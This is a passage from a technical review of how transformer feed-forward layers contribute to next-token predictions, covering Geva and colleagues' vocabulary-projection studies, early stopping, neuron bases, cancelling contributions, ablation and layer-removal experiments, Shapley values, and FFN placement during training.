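Adding an FFN's output to the residual stream also usually left the stream's top token in first place, even though the FFN's output on its own ranked a different token first. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the FFN's top token and more often one that neither the stream nor the FFN had ranked first. Geva and colleagues checked 100 such changes in the last layer and found that 66 replaced the top token with an unrelated word (for example, "people" became "same") and 34 with a related one ("later" became "earlier"). An FFN's top token is therefore a poor guide to how the FFN affects the prediction, even in the last layer.

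They conjectured that FFNs might "veto" the leading token and so let another candidate through.

### Promotion rather than veto

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues tested the conjecture on the same 16-layer model and on a 24-layer GPT-2. For each of 2,000 pieces of text, they looked at the FFN update that moved the model's final prediction into first place for good, and at the update that pushed a leading token furthest down the ranking. For each update, they took the ten neurons in that FFN that wrote the longest vectors and recorded the scores these gave the token that had moved.

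| Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token takes the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, leading token drops | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| 16-layer model, token takes the lead for good | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| 16-layer model, leading token drops | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

FFNs seem to change the top prediction mostly by promoting other tokens, not by vetoing the current top token. The tokens that lost the top place had mean scores close to zero, which suggests that other tokens overtook them by gaining. A veto should have given them clearly negative scores. This is reasonable evidence against a general veto, but it is indirect, because the scores cover ten neurons out of thousands and leave out the tokens that moved into the top place. The difference between the old and new top tokens' scores would have tested the idea directly.

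The 2022 paper also revised the account of the early layers. This time, graduate students read the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors and looked for any shared theme, whether or not it predicted the next word. They found themes, such as drinks or pronouns, at every depth. In the 16-layer model, 55% of the top tokens fitted a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors. In a 12-layer GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. So at least some early value vectors align with the unembedding, even if they rarely predict the next token.

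Whole FFN outputs were harder to interpret. Excluding function words and punctuation, only 20% of their top tokens fit a theme in the 16-layer model and 12% in GPT-2. One can calculate exactly how much an FFN adds to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", but the FFN's top tokens may look like noise.

To test whether value vectors have the effects their top tokens suggest, Geva and colleagues picked ten in GPT-2 that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. The value vectors therefore influence what the model writes in roughly the expected direction, but some of that influence may come through later layers rather than from their direct contributions to the logits.

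### Stopping early

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the active neurons could be used to detect when the model's top token stops changing. They grouped the value vectors of the 16-layer model into 10,000 clusters by direction. For 10,000 pieces of text, they recorded which clusters each layer's ten dominant neurons belonged to, and whether the model's final prediction became the top token at that layer and remained so through the last layer. On new text, they stopped the model at the first layer where the active clusters were more similar to those recorded at such layers than to those recorded before the top token had stopped changing.

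The token that led at the stopping point was the model's final choice 94.1% of the time. In those correct cases, the rule skipped an average of 3.2 layers, or 20% of the model. Classifiers trained on the stream itself did about equally well, with 94.4% accuracy and an average of 3.0 layers skipped.

Many late layers therefore leave the top token unchanged. They can still move probability between tokens, which matters if an explanation is meant to reproduce the whole distribution. They may also write large vectors, so their direct contributions to individual logits can be large even when stopping before them would give the same top token.

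### Do neurons write in the same coordinates at every depth?

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens partly because the residual stream's coordinates seemed to drift from layer to layer. If each layer's neurons wrote to the stream in its own coordinate system, decoding them all with the same unembedding matrix would make little sense.

Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, tested this by taking a neuron's output $m_i v_i$, which normally enters the stream at the neuron's own layer, and adding it at other layers instead. They found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which we would not expect if each layer encoded information in its own way. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), describes this as an "approximately fixed basis" and reports that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about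 as well as trained methods do.

This can be consistent with the tuned lens results. The tuned lens decodes the whole stream, and the typical make-up of the stream changes as layers add to it. A single value vector can keep its meaning while the stream changes.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used only model weights. They decoded each neuron's weight vector into one score per vocabulary token and measured the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens have scores far from the rest. Adding the same number to every score leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so this measure avoids the problem with raw logits. Neurons that other researchers had already linked to a single concept had high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B, higher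 than 95%.

Most neurons mix several concepts, so Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to try to separate them. It starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times in all. Deleting one of the resulting directions selectively weakened the neuron's response to particular inputs or its promotion of a particular concept.

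They also tested whether the directions describe what activates a neuron. A language model described each direction, then wrote some texts that fit the description and some that didn't. A direction passed if the texts that fit activated the neuron significantly more. Across four layers in two models, ROTATE scored between 0.46 and 0.71. Features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts) scored between 0.33 and 0.49, and random directions scored at most 0.25.

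This is good evidence that vocabulary directions capture something real about neurons, but Avrahamy and colleagues chose the four layers because they expected the vocabulary reading to work there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used middle-to-late layers, where the stream aligns best with the unembedding. They could include an early layer of Gemma-2-2B-it because that model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In tests over a wider range of depths, ROTATE still beat random directions, but its largest gains came in middle-to-late layers. A simpler method that repeatedly took a neuron's top tokens did no better than chance on Gemma. Both results are reasons to be cautious about interpreting early neurons directly from their top tokens.

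Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have also returned to neurons, calling them "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since it may play a different role in combination with others. His doubt matters a lot when someone explains an FFN's total contribution by pointing to a handful of neurons, but less for the total itself, which includes every neuron whether or not anyone can describe it.

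### What a shared basis would allow

Calculating direct contributions does not require the layers to share a basis, because the unembedding applies the same columns to layer 5's output as to layer 30's. A shared basis does matter for interpreting the result.

Suppose layer 5 adds 0.1 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and layer 30 adds 1. If both layers represent information in the coordinates that the unembedding uses, layer 5 contributed little in favour of "Paris". But if later layers have to transform layer 5's output into those coordinates, the 0.1 only reflects how that output happens to line up with two columns of the unembedding. Layer 5 might still have computed most of the information that identifies the city.

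Layers can also share a basis that the unembedding does not read. In the invented four-layer model, the note about France means the same at every depth but contributes nothing directly to any logit. Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons with the J-lens, which includes effects that pass through later layers, so their fixed basis can include coordinates like this one. Their result therefore gives more support to comparing the concepts that neurons in different layers write than to ranking layers by direct contribution. Such a ranking requires evidence that the layers write in the unembedding's own coordinates, and that evidence is strongest for the middle-to-late layers.

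### Contributions that cancel

Even if all layers share exactly the same basis, a single neuron in a later layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote. Let $w$ be a direction of length 1, and suppose a neuron in layer 10 writes $5w$. Ignoring normalisation, a neuron in layer 20 with key $w$ and value vector $-w$ then has an activation of 5 and writes $-5w$. If $w$ favours "Paris", both layers make large direct contributions to the "Paris" logit, but these contributions sum to zero.

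Percentages can mislead when contributions partly cancel. In the two-layer model, the contributions to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" are −0.2 from the embedding, +0.2 from each attention sublayer, +1.4 from the FFN of layer 1 and −0.4 from the FFN of layer 2. They add up to 1.2, so the FFN of layer 1 supplies 117% of the lead. If we ignore the signs, the total is 2.4 and the same FFN supplies 58%. Both percentages are correct, but a ranking of layers should keep the signs and report both totals, because the gap between them shows how much the contributions cancel.

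Results from Geva and colleagues (2022) suggest that opposing contributions are common near the end of a model. In layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of the 16-layer model, some of the dominant neurons strongly lowered the logit of the current top token. The most extreme scores, positive and negative, came from under 2% of the value vectors. Some of these vectors, in the upper layers, favour tokens that are unlikely in almost any context. Geva and colleagues think these vectors may leave the top tokens of the prediction unchanged. That is possible if they lower the raw logits of all the leading tokens by about the same amount, because the differences between those logits would barely change.

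A layer's output can affect the prediction even if a later layer erases it. In the example with $w$, a neuron in layer 15 could have responded to the $5w$ before layer 20 removed it. The direct contributions of layers 10 and 20 would still cancel, even though the prediction depended on layer 10. Self-repair can produce the reverse, where a layer has a large direct contribution but removing it barely changes the prediction.

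Cancellation also causes problems when an explanation gives layers different weights. If it multiplies layer 10's output by 1 and layer 20's by 0.5, the two outputs no longer cancel, which leaves $2.5w$ in favour of "Paris" that is not in the model's final residual stream.

### How the rest of the layer dilutes an FFN

An FFN adds its output to an existing stream, so its effect on the prediction depends partly on the scores the stream already gives each token. If the stream scores "Paris" 2 and "Rome" 1, an FFN that adds 2 to "Rome" makes "Rome" the top token. If the stream scores them 10 and 1, the same addition leaves "Paris" well ahead. This helps explain why Geva and colleagues often found that the stream's top token stayed the same after an FFN whose own top token was different.

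The final normalisation can further reduce an FFN's effect on the logits. Suppose the stream is (7, 1) before the last FFN, and the FFN adds another (7, 1). The final stream is (14, 2), and $\sigma$ is 10. The logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "the" are 1.4, 0.2 and −1.2, and the FFN supplied half of each, measured by direct contribution. Without the FFN, the stream would be (7, 1) and $\sigma$ would be 5, so the logits would be the same, because the FFN only doubles the stream's length and the normalisation cancels that change.

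For an output $m$ that is small compared with the stream $x$ it joins, the change in a token's logit after RMSNorm is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_v \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(m - \frac{m \cdot x}{x \cdot x}\,x\right)\cdot u_v$$

The subtracted term is the part of $m$ that points along the stream. It counts in full towards the direct contribution, but after normalisation it has almost no effect on the prediction. Taking logit differences does not remove this problem, because lengthening the stream also scales up every difference in the table of direct contributions.

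*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) treats the FFN, the residual connection around it and the neighbouring normalisation as one block. It measures how the block changes each input token's influence on a position's vector, so its results cannot be compared numerically with direct contributions to logits. Grouping these components also makes sense for logits, because an FFN can add a large vector to the residual stream and barely change the prediction. This can happen when the stream already strongly favours one token or when the vector mostly repeats the stream's existing direction.

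## Removing or relocating feed-forward networks

Ablating an FFN captures its effects through later layers, which its direct contribution leaves out. The result depends on what replaces the FFN's output and how much of the rest of the layer is removed with it. Many of the best-known experiments remove whole layers, including attention, so they can't isolate the FFN's effect.

### What to put in place of an output

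Ablating the FFN of layer $l$ involves two runs of the model on the same prompt. The first run is unmodified. The second adds a replacement vector $r$ to the residual stream in place of $m_l$, so all later layers compute from the altered stream. The distance between the two runs' next-token probabilities measures the FFN's total effect for that choice of $r$.

Zero ablation sets $r$ to zero, so the stream passes the FFN unchanged. Mean ablation sets $r$ to the FFN's average output over a large sample of text. The two can give very different results when part of the output is the same on every prompt. For example, suppose an FFN adds 10 to one coordinate on half of all prompts and 12 on the other half. Zero ablation removes the full 10 or 12, while mean ablation always adds 11, so the coordinate is off by only 1. If later layers work properly only when that coordinate is near 11, zero ablation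 may badly distort the prediction, while mean ablation removes only the information that distinguishes one prompt from another.

The mean can also be a value that the FFN never writes. For example, an FFN that writes 5 on half of all prompts and −5 on the rest has a mean of 0. One can instead insert the FFN's output from another, random prompt, but the result then depends on which prompt is chosen, so one has to average over many.

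Whole-layer ablation removes a layer's attention and FFN outputs together, usually by setting both to zero, so that $x_l = x_{l-1}$. Its effect is generally not the sum of the two separate effects. For example, if attention retrieves a fact and the FFN in the same layer turns it into a prediction, removing either one loses the prediction, and removing both has the same effect.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

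Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version of this experiment on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers. They used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Besides deleting each layer, they swapped each pair of adjacent layers, running layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. They compared the altered model's predictions with the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the share of positions where the top token stayed the same.

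When a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. The models are robust only in a relative sense, since at the low end more than a quarter of their top predictions changed. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Both layers still write to the residual stream after a swap, so many middle layers seem able to do most of their computation without their neighbour's output.

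A model without its first layer spread its probability widely over the vocabulary instead of settling on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the embedding, and that deleting it gives all later layers inputs unlike their usual ones. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

### Four proposed stages

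Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose that models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention focuses on the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up the meaning of words in context | A classifier can best tell a word's senses apart using middle layers |
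| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and narrows the distribution | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

A prediction neuron's value vector gives a few tokens unusually high static scores, and a suppression neuron's value vector gives a few tokens unusually low ones. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the models. To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, which fits the proposal.

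The deletion experiments support only part of this account. They distinguish the ends of the network from the middle, but feature engineering and prediction ensembling both occur in the part that tolerates deletion, so the boundary between those two stages depends on the other evidence. The neuron labels also come from weights alone, but in a gated FFN a neuron's activation can be negative, as it was for the "John" neuron in Llama, and a negative activation would turn suppression into promotion. Lad and colleagues included gated models from the Llama and Qwen families. They caution that the boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may take different paths. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they call their account a hypothesis.

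### What later layers need from earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much deleting a layer changes what later layers write. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school-level maths problems. For each problem, they recorded the output $\delta_l$ of every layer, then skipped an earlier layer $s$ and recorded the new outputs $\bar\delta_l$. The relative change in layer $l$ is

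$$\frac{\lVert \delta_l - \bar\delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \delta_l \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for a vector's length. They kept the largest change over all positions and problems, in case a layer is needed only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although it changed the model's final output about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important adjustments to the prediction, mostly independently of one another.

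If later layers respond little to a layer's output, that layer's total effect should be close to its direct contribution, apart from the effects of the final normalisation. Direct contributions should therefore be a better guide to the second half of such a model than to the first. They can still mislead, because a change that is small relative to a vector's length may affect which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

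Another experiment tested whether skipping a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text changed anything after that point. Except for a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, so the second half mostly computes information about the next token.

Csordás and colleagues also expected harder problems to need more layers, because a model can use an intermediate result only in layers after the one that produced it. They scored how deep the influential layers were on questions with different numbers of reasoning steps and on maths problems of different difficulty. The score did not rise with difficulty. However, they used only 20 examples per level, and difficulty is a rough proxy for the number of steps a problem needs, so they could have missed a small increase.

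Belrose and colleagues saw little effect when they deleted late layers, which may seem to conflict with the finding that these layers matter about equally for the output. The choice of text probably explains some of the difference. Csordás and colleagues chose maths because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to changes in a model's layers.

### Sharing the credit between layers

Deleting one layer at a time gives a poor account of layers that can stand in for each other. Either can go without harm, so both seem useless. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a team between its members, offer a way round this. A layer's Shapley value is the average improvement it makes when someone adds the layers back one by one, in every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the layers in $S$ in place, and there are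 $n$ layers, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in $S$ come before layer $i$. With two layers, there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

A two-layer model might answer 80% of questions correctly with both layers, 70% with only layer 1, 30% with only layer 2, and 25% with neither. Layer 1 raises accuracy by 45 points if it is added first and by 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 47.5 points. Layer 2 raises accuracy by 5 points if added first and 10 if added second, so its Shapley value is 7.5 points. The two values add up to 55 points, the total gain from adding both layers.

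The table compares this model with two others, also invented. In the first, either layer can fully compensate for the loss of the other. In the second, neither layer has any effect without the other.

| Model | Neither | Only 1 | Only 2 | Both | Loss if 1 or 2 is removed | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 25 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 50, 10 | 47.5, 7.5 |
| Backups | 25 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0, 0 | 27.5, 27.5 |
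| Partners | 25 | 25 | 25 | 80 | 55, 55 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The Shapley value gives credit to the backup layers, which single deletions miss. But it gives the backups and the partners identical scores, even though removing one layer does nothing in the model with backups and ruins the model with partners.

### Removing FFNs and attention separately

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate Shapley value for each attention sublayer and each FFN. They also removed each one individually, so their results give much better evidence about FFNs than whole-layer deletions do. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six sets of questions about science, common sense and reading comprehension. Each FFN in Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a set of eight alternative networks of which the model uses only some for each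 token.

Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, so there are $2^{64}$ possible combinations. To keep the work manageable, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four adjacent sublayers at a time. They argue that this inflates the values but leaves their order correct, because a model that has lost many sublayers predicts no better than chance anyway. But the order may also be wrong. If an FFN's backup is ten layers later, no sample removes both, and neither gets credit for the work they share. Because at least 60 of the 64 sublayers always remain, the estimates also measure nearly the same thing as single deletions, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between single deletions and full Shapley values would be.

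Three early sublayers stood out in each model, and Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers. The table gives the average drop in performance after removing one cornerstone layer or one other sublayer.

| Model | Cornerstones | Share of total Shapley value | Drop, cornerstone | Drop, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 1, FFN 1, FFN 2 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 1, FFN 1, FFN 4 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
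| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 1, FFN 1, FFN 2 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing one cornerstone layer often reduced a Llama model's performance to chance, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. The last layer's feed-forward network also had one of the four highest Shapley values on some tasks, including two of the six for Llama 3 8B.

An early FFN can therefore be indispensable even though decoding FFN outputs reveals least in the early layers. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, the top tokens of early value vectors almost never matched the next word. The removal results come from different models, but both findings fit the idea that early FFNs mainly prepare the stream for later layers. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that the cornerstones process the embeddings into a form that all later layers build on. They present this as a hypothesis, and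 collapse after removal can't confirm it, because a model may also collapse when its later layers receive inputs they can't handle.

### A cheap score in place of ablation

Ablating every layer takes one full run of the test set per layer. Researchers who want to shrink models often use a cheaper score, which compares the stream just before a layer with the stream just after it:

$$1 - \frac{x_{l-1} \cdot x_l}{\lVert x_{l-1} \rVert \, \lVert x_l \rVert}$$

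The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, so a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged gets a score of 0. A single run of the test set gives the scores for all layers.

A small change to the invented four-layer model shows what can go wrong. Layer 1 now writes its note about France as 0.3 instead of 4, while each of the other three layers still adds 2 to "Paris" when the note is present. Layer 1 changes the stream from (0, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 0.3), and the next three layers change it to (2, 3, 0.3), (4, 3, 0.3) and (6, 3, 0.3).

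| Layer | Similarity score | Top token if the layer is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | Rome |
| 2 | 0.167 | Paris |
| 3 | 0.057 | Paris |
| 4 | 0.016 | Paris |

Layer 1 has the lowest score, but it's the only layer necessary for the answer. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove how extreme this mismatch can be. For any dataset without duplicate inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that answers all the inputs correctly but gets them all wrong when its lowest-scoring layer, which has that score, is removed. The proof relies on what they call a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small early change.

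A constructed model is weak evidence of how often trained models behave this way, so they also removed whole layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two layers and the last two, which obviously mattered. Among the remaining layers, higher similarity scores were only weakly to moderately associated with larger losses, with correlations of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. One layer about halfway through OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66%. That layer is also a counterexample to the idea that a model can work well without any single layer except those at the ends.

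Hinostroza and colleagues report that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases, but this figure overstates the problem. They ranked 28 layers by each measure and counted even a one-place difference in rank as a misjudgement. A random ranking would give a layer the wrong rank 96.4% of the time (27 out of 28), and a fairly good one could also miss most exact ranks when many layers cause similar losses. When they ignored small errors, the figure fell to 53.6%. That result and the weak correlations are better reasons to distrust cosine similarity.

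Their alternative measure of a layer's relevance is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses when the layer is removed. If a model gets 75% of questions right where guessing gets 25%, it is 50 points above chance. If its accuracy falls to 65% without the layer, it has lost 10 of those points, and the layer's relevance is 0.2. By this measure, a layer's relevance varied a lot between tasks. Removing one layer of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on maths problems and by about 1% on coding problems. Removing a late layer of Mistral improved its maths accuracy by about 25%.

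Accuracy is a sensible measure if the goal is a smaller model that still does its job, but it is less suited to explaining predictions. The Mistral layer clearly affected the maths answers, but because the effect was harmful, a ranking by accuracy loss would place it at the bottom. A layer can also shift a lot of probability without changing which answer is most likely. Comparing the output distributions, as Lad and colleagues did, is a better way to find out which layers shape a prediction.

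The data used to measure relevance also matters. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B in steps, taking out the least relevant part and then measuring relevance again. The intact model averaged 70.0 on eight benchmarks. When they measured relevance on a mixture of training data from all eight, the smaller model averaged 65.0, compared with 60.1 when they used cosine similarity to choose what to remove. When they measured relevance only on C4, a collection of web text, the average fell to 50.2. With cosine similarity, the average stayed near 60 whichever data they used.

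### Self-repair and unfamiliar inputs

Two problems affect every ablation of a trained model, and they bias the results in opposite directions.

The first is self-repair, in which later layers make up for the missing output. Lad and colleagues suggest it as one reason why the middle of a network tolerates deletion. Because of self-repair, a small loss can mean either that the layer did little or that it did something important that other layers could take over. Measuring the direct effect too can help separate these cases. If it is much larger than the total effect, later layers offset the loss. Another test is to remove two layers suspected of backing each other up. If they do, the loss should be far larger than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

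The amount of self-repair also depends on the removed layer's position. Removing layer 10 of 40 leaves 30 later layers that can compensate. Only the final normalisation follows the last layer, so no other layer can compensate for its removal.

The second problem is that ablation gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. An FFN in layer 20 was trained on streams that always included the output of layer 1. Without that output, its neurons may respond in ways unrelated to the missing information. The loss then includes the effect of those responses and overstates what layer 1 contributed. Mean ablation reduces this problem, but even a typical output may not fit the rest of the prompt. The overstatement should be largest for early layers, because more layers receive the altered stream.

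Together, these two problems could produce part of the pattern that Lad and colleagues found. The first layer would look more important than it is because so many layers malfunction without it. The middle layers would look less important than they are because other layers compensate for their removal, while nothing would compensate for removing the last layer. I would be surprised if these problems fully explained a collapse to random guessing, but they make it hard to interpret differences between early, middle and late layers as differences in contribution.

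### Training a model without some of its FFNs

A little more training repairs some of the damage from an ablation. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned what was left. After that, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and even removing random layers gave a competitive model. The choice did matter when they removed half. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the fine-tuned models averaged 42.2 when the layers to remove were chosen by accuracy, 31.2 when they were chosen by cosine similarity and 20.5 when they were chosen at random.

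Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, left out some FFNs before training instead of ablating them afterward. As a result, no layer was trained to rely on an output that was later removed.

They began with three standard Llama-style models: one with 285 million parameters and 12 layers, and two with 570 million parameters, of which one had 24 layers and the other 40. In the altered versions, some layers had only attention, and the others had wider FFNs to keep the total number of parameters almost the same. The layers with FFNs formed one continuous block at the start, middle or end of the model. This block covered 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the layers, where 100% was the standard model.

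In the 24-layer model, for example, 70% rounds down to 16 layers. The block covers layers 1–16 in the first placement, 5–20 in the middle and 9–24 in the final one. Each FFN normally has 4,480 neurons, so spreading the same total over 16 layers gives each about 6,720. At 10%, only two layers keep an FFN, with about 53,760 neurons each.

Ikeda and colleagues trained every version on educational web text and tested it on language modelling, common sense, science questions and factual recall. They report relative improvement over the standard model, so an accuracy that rises from 40% to 42% counts as +5%. The table shows the three best versions of each model, with results averaged over six tasks.

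| Rank | 12 layers | 24 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final 90%, +4.72% | Middle 70%, +1.81% | First 90%, +3.41% |
| 2 | Middle 90%, +4.35% | Final 90%, +1.34% | Middle 70%, +3.36% |
| 3 | Middle 70%, +3.78% | Middle 50%, +0.70% | Middle 90%, +2.62% |

Concentrating the FFNs in 10% or 30% of the layers nearly always made the model worse. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 1.57% to 19.07% higher than the standard model's. When the FFNs were spread over 70% or 90% of the layers, many versions beat the standard model. In the 12- and 24-layer models, placing the FFNs in the middle or final layers usually worked better than placing them in the first layers. This pattern was weaker at 40 layers, where the version with FFNs in the first 90% of layers performed best.

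They then trained 40-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters, using only the 70% versions. The middle placement improved on the standard model by 1.29% on average, the first placement by 0.69% and the final placement by 0.52%. The middle placement's largest gains included 6.47% in perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word and 3.06% on factual recall.

Ikeda and colleagues conclude that placing FFNs in the middle 70% of layers consistently works best, but their rankings support a weaker claim. This placement came third, first and second in the smaller models, and it was the only one in the top three every time. It's a reliable choice, but some of its leads are so small that they could be due to chance differences between training runs.

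They also used the results to give each layer an importance score. When a version did worse than the standard model, they divided the drop in performance equally among the layers without FFNs. In the 40-layer model, the version with final placement at 50% had no FFNs in layers 1–20 and did 2.04% worse, so each of those layers received 0.102 points. A layer's score was the average of its points over all versions in which it had no FFN. Scores were above average for layers 3–10 of 12, 7–18 of 24 and 5–28 of 40.

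The design of this score favours middle layers. A layer near the centre loses its FFN only in versions where at most half the layers have one, and those are mostly the versions that did badly. The outermost layers also lose theirs in the 70% and 90% versions, many of which did well. The middle layers would therefore score as more important even if placement made no difference. Comparing placements at the same percentage gives better evidence, and it shows a smaller and less consistent advantage for the middle layers.

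### Where capacity helps and what a trained model needs

In a 12-layer model, the middle 70% covers layers 3–10, so layers 1 and 2 have no FFN. Zhang and colleagues found the FFNs in those two layers indispensable in Llama 3 8B. The models differ greatly in size, but the two findings would be compatible even if the models were the same size.

Zhang and colleagues removed an FFN from a trained model, in which every later layer had adapted to its output. Ikeda and colleagues trained models without that FFN from the start, so attention and the remaining FFNs could learn to perform its function. An early FFN may therefore be essential to one model and unnecessary in another trained without it. Ikeda and colleagues' models also had wider FFNs in the layers that kept them, so an improvement may come from the extra width as much as from the absence of the other FFNs.

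The experiments by Ikeda and colleagues suggest where a designer should place a fixed number of parameters. They don't measure how much each FFN contributes to a standard model's predictions, and they give no reason to weight the middle layers more heavily when explaining such a model.

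## Ways to combine and reweight layers

Layer weights can be applied inside a model or only in an explanation of its prediction. Halving a layer's output while the model runs changes the input to every later layer and may change their outputs too. If the outputs are instead recorded during a normal run and one is halved afterwards, only the explanation changes.

In the invented four-layer model, layer 1 writes a 4 to a coordinate that marks France, and layers 2 to 4 each add 2 to the score for "Paris" if that coordinate is 4. Halving layer 1's output inside the model reduces the coordinate to 2, so the later layers add nothing and the model predicts "Rome". Halving it only in an explanation changes no score, because the unembedding doesn't use that coordinate. Halving layer 4's output in either place gives "Paris" 5 and "Rome" 3, because no later layer uses that output.

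### The model's own combination

A standard transformer gives every output a coefficient of 1, but some outputs still have more influence than others. In the invented two-layer model, layer 1's attention wrote (1, 0) and its FFN wrote (6, −1). The FFN contributed six times as much to the "Paris" logit because its vector had a larger component in the "Paris" direction.

The stream also tends to get longer as layers add to it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how this shrinks each layer's share of the total, which the Kimi team calls dilution. If every output had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others, each output would be half as long as the stream after four additions and a tenth as long after a hundred. The final normalisation divides every output by the same $\sigma$, so dilution alone doesn't favour early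 layers in the final prediction. Late layers can also offset dilution by writing longer vectors, as Lombardo and colleagues found.

An explanation's layer weights also have no definite meaning without a rule for handling $\sigma$ in the normalisation. Suppose we double every output in the two-layer model, including the embedding. Recomputing $\sigma$ cancels the doubling, so "Paris" keeps its probability of 0.73, whereas holding $\sigma$ at 5 doubles all the logits and raises the probability to 0.91.

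### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write each logit as an unweighted sum over the model's components. Adding logits multiplies odds rather than averaging probabilities.

Suppose one layer's output, decoded separately, gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, while another's gives them 0.5 each. The odds are 9 to 1 for the first layer and 1 to 1 for the second. The table shows three ways to combine the outputs and each result's Hellinger distance from the sum of logits, which is what a model with only these two outputs would compute at a fixed scale.

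| Rule | Paris | Rome | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Average the logits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Add the logits | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second layer gives both cities the same probability, so it contributes nothing to the sum. In both averages, however, its even split pulls the result towards 0.5.

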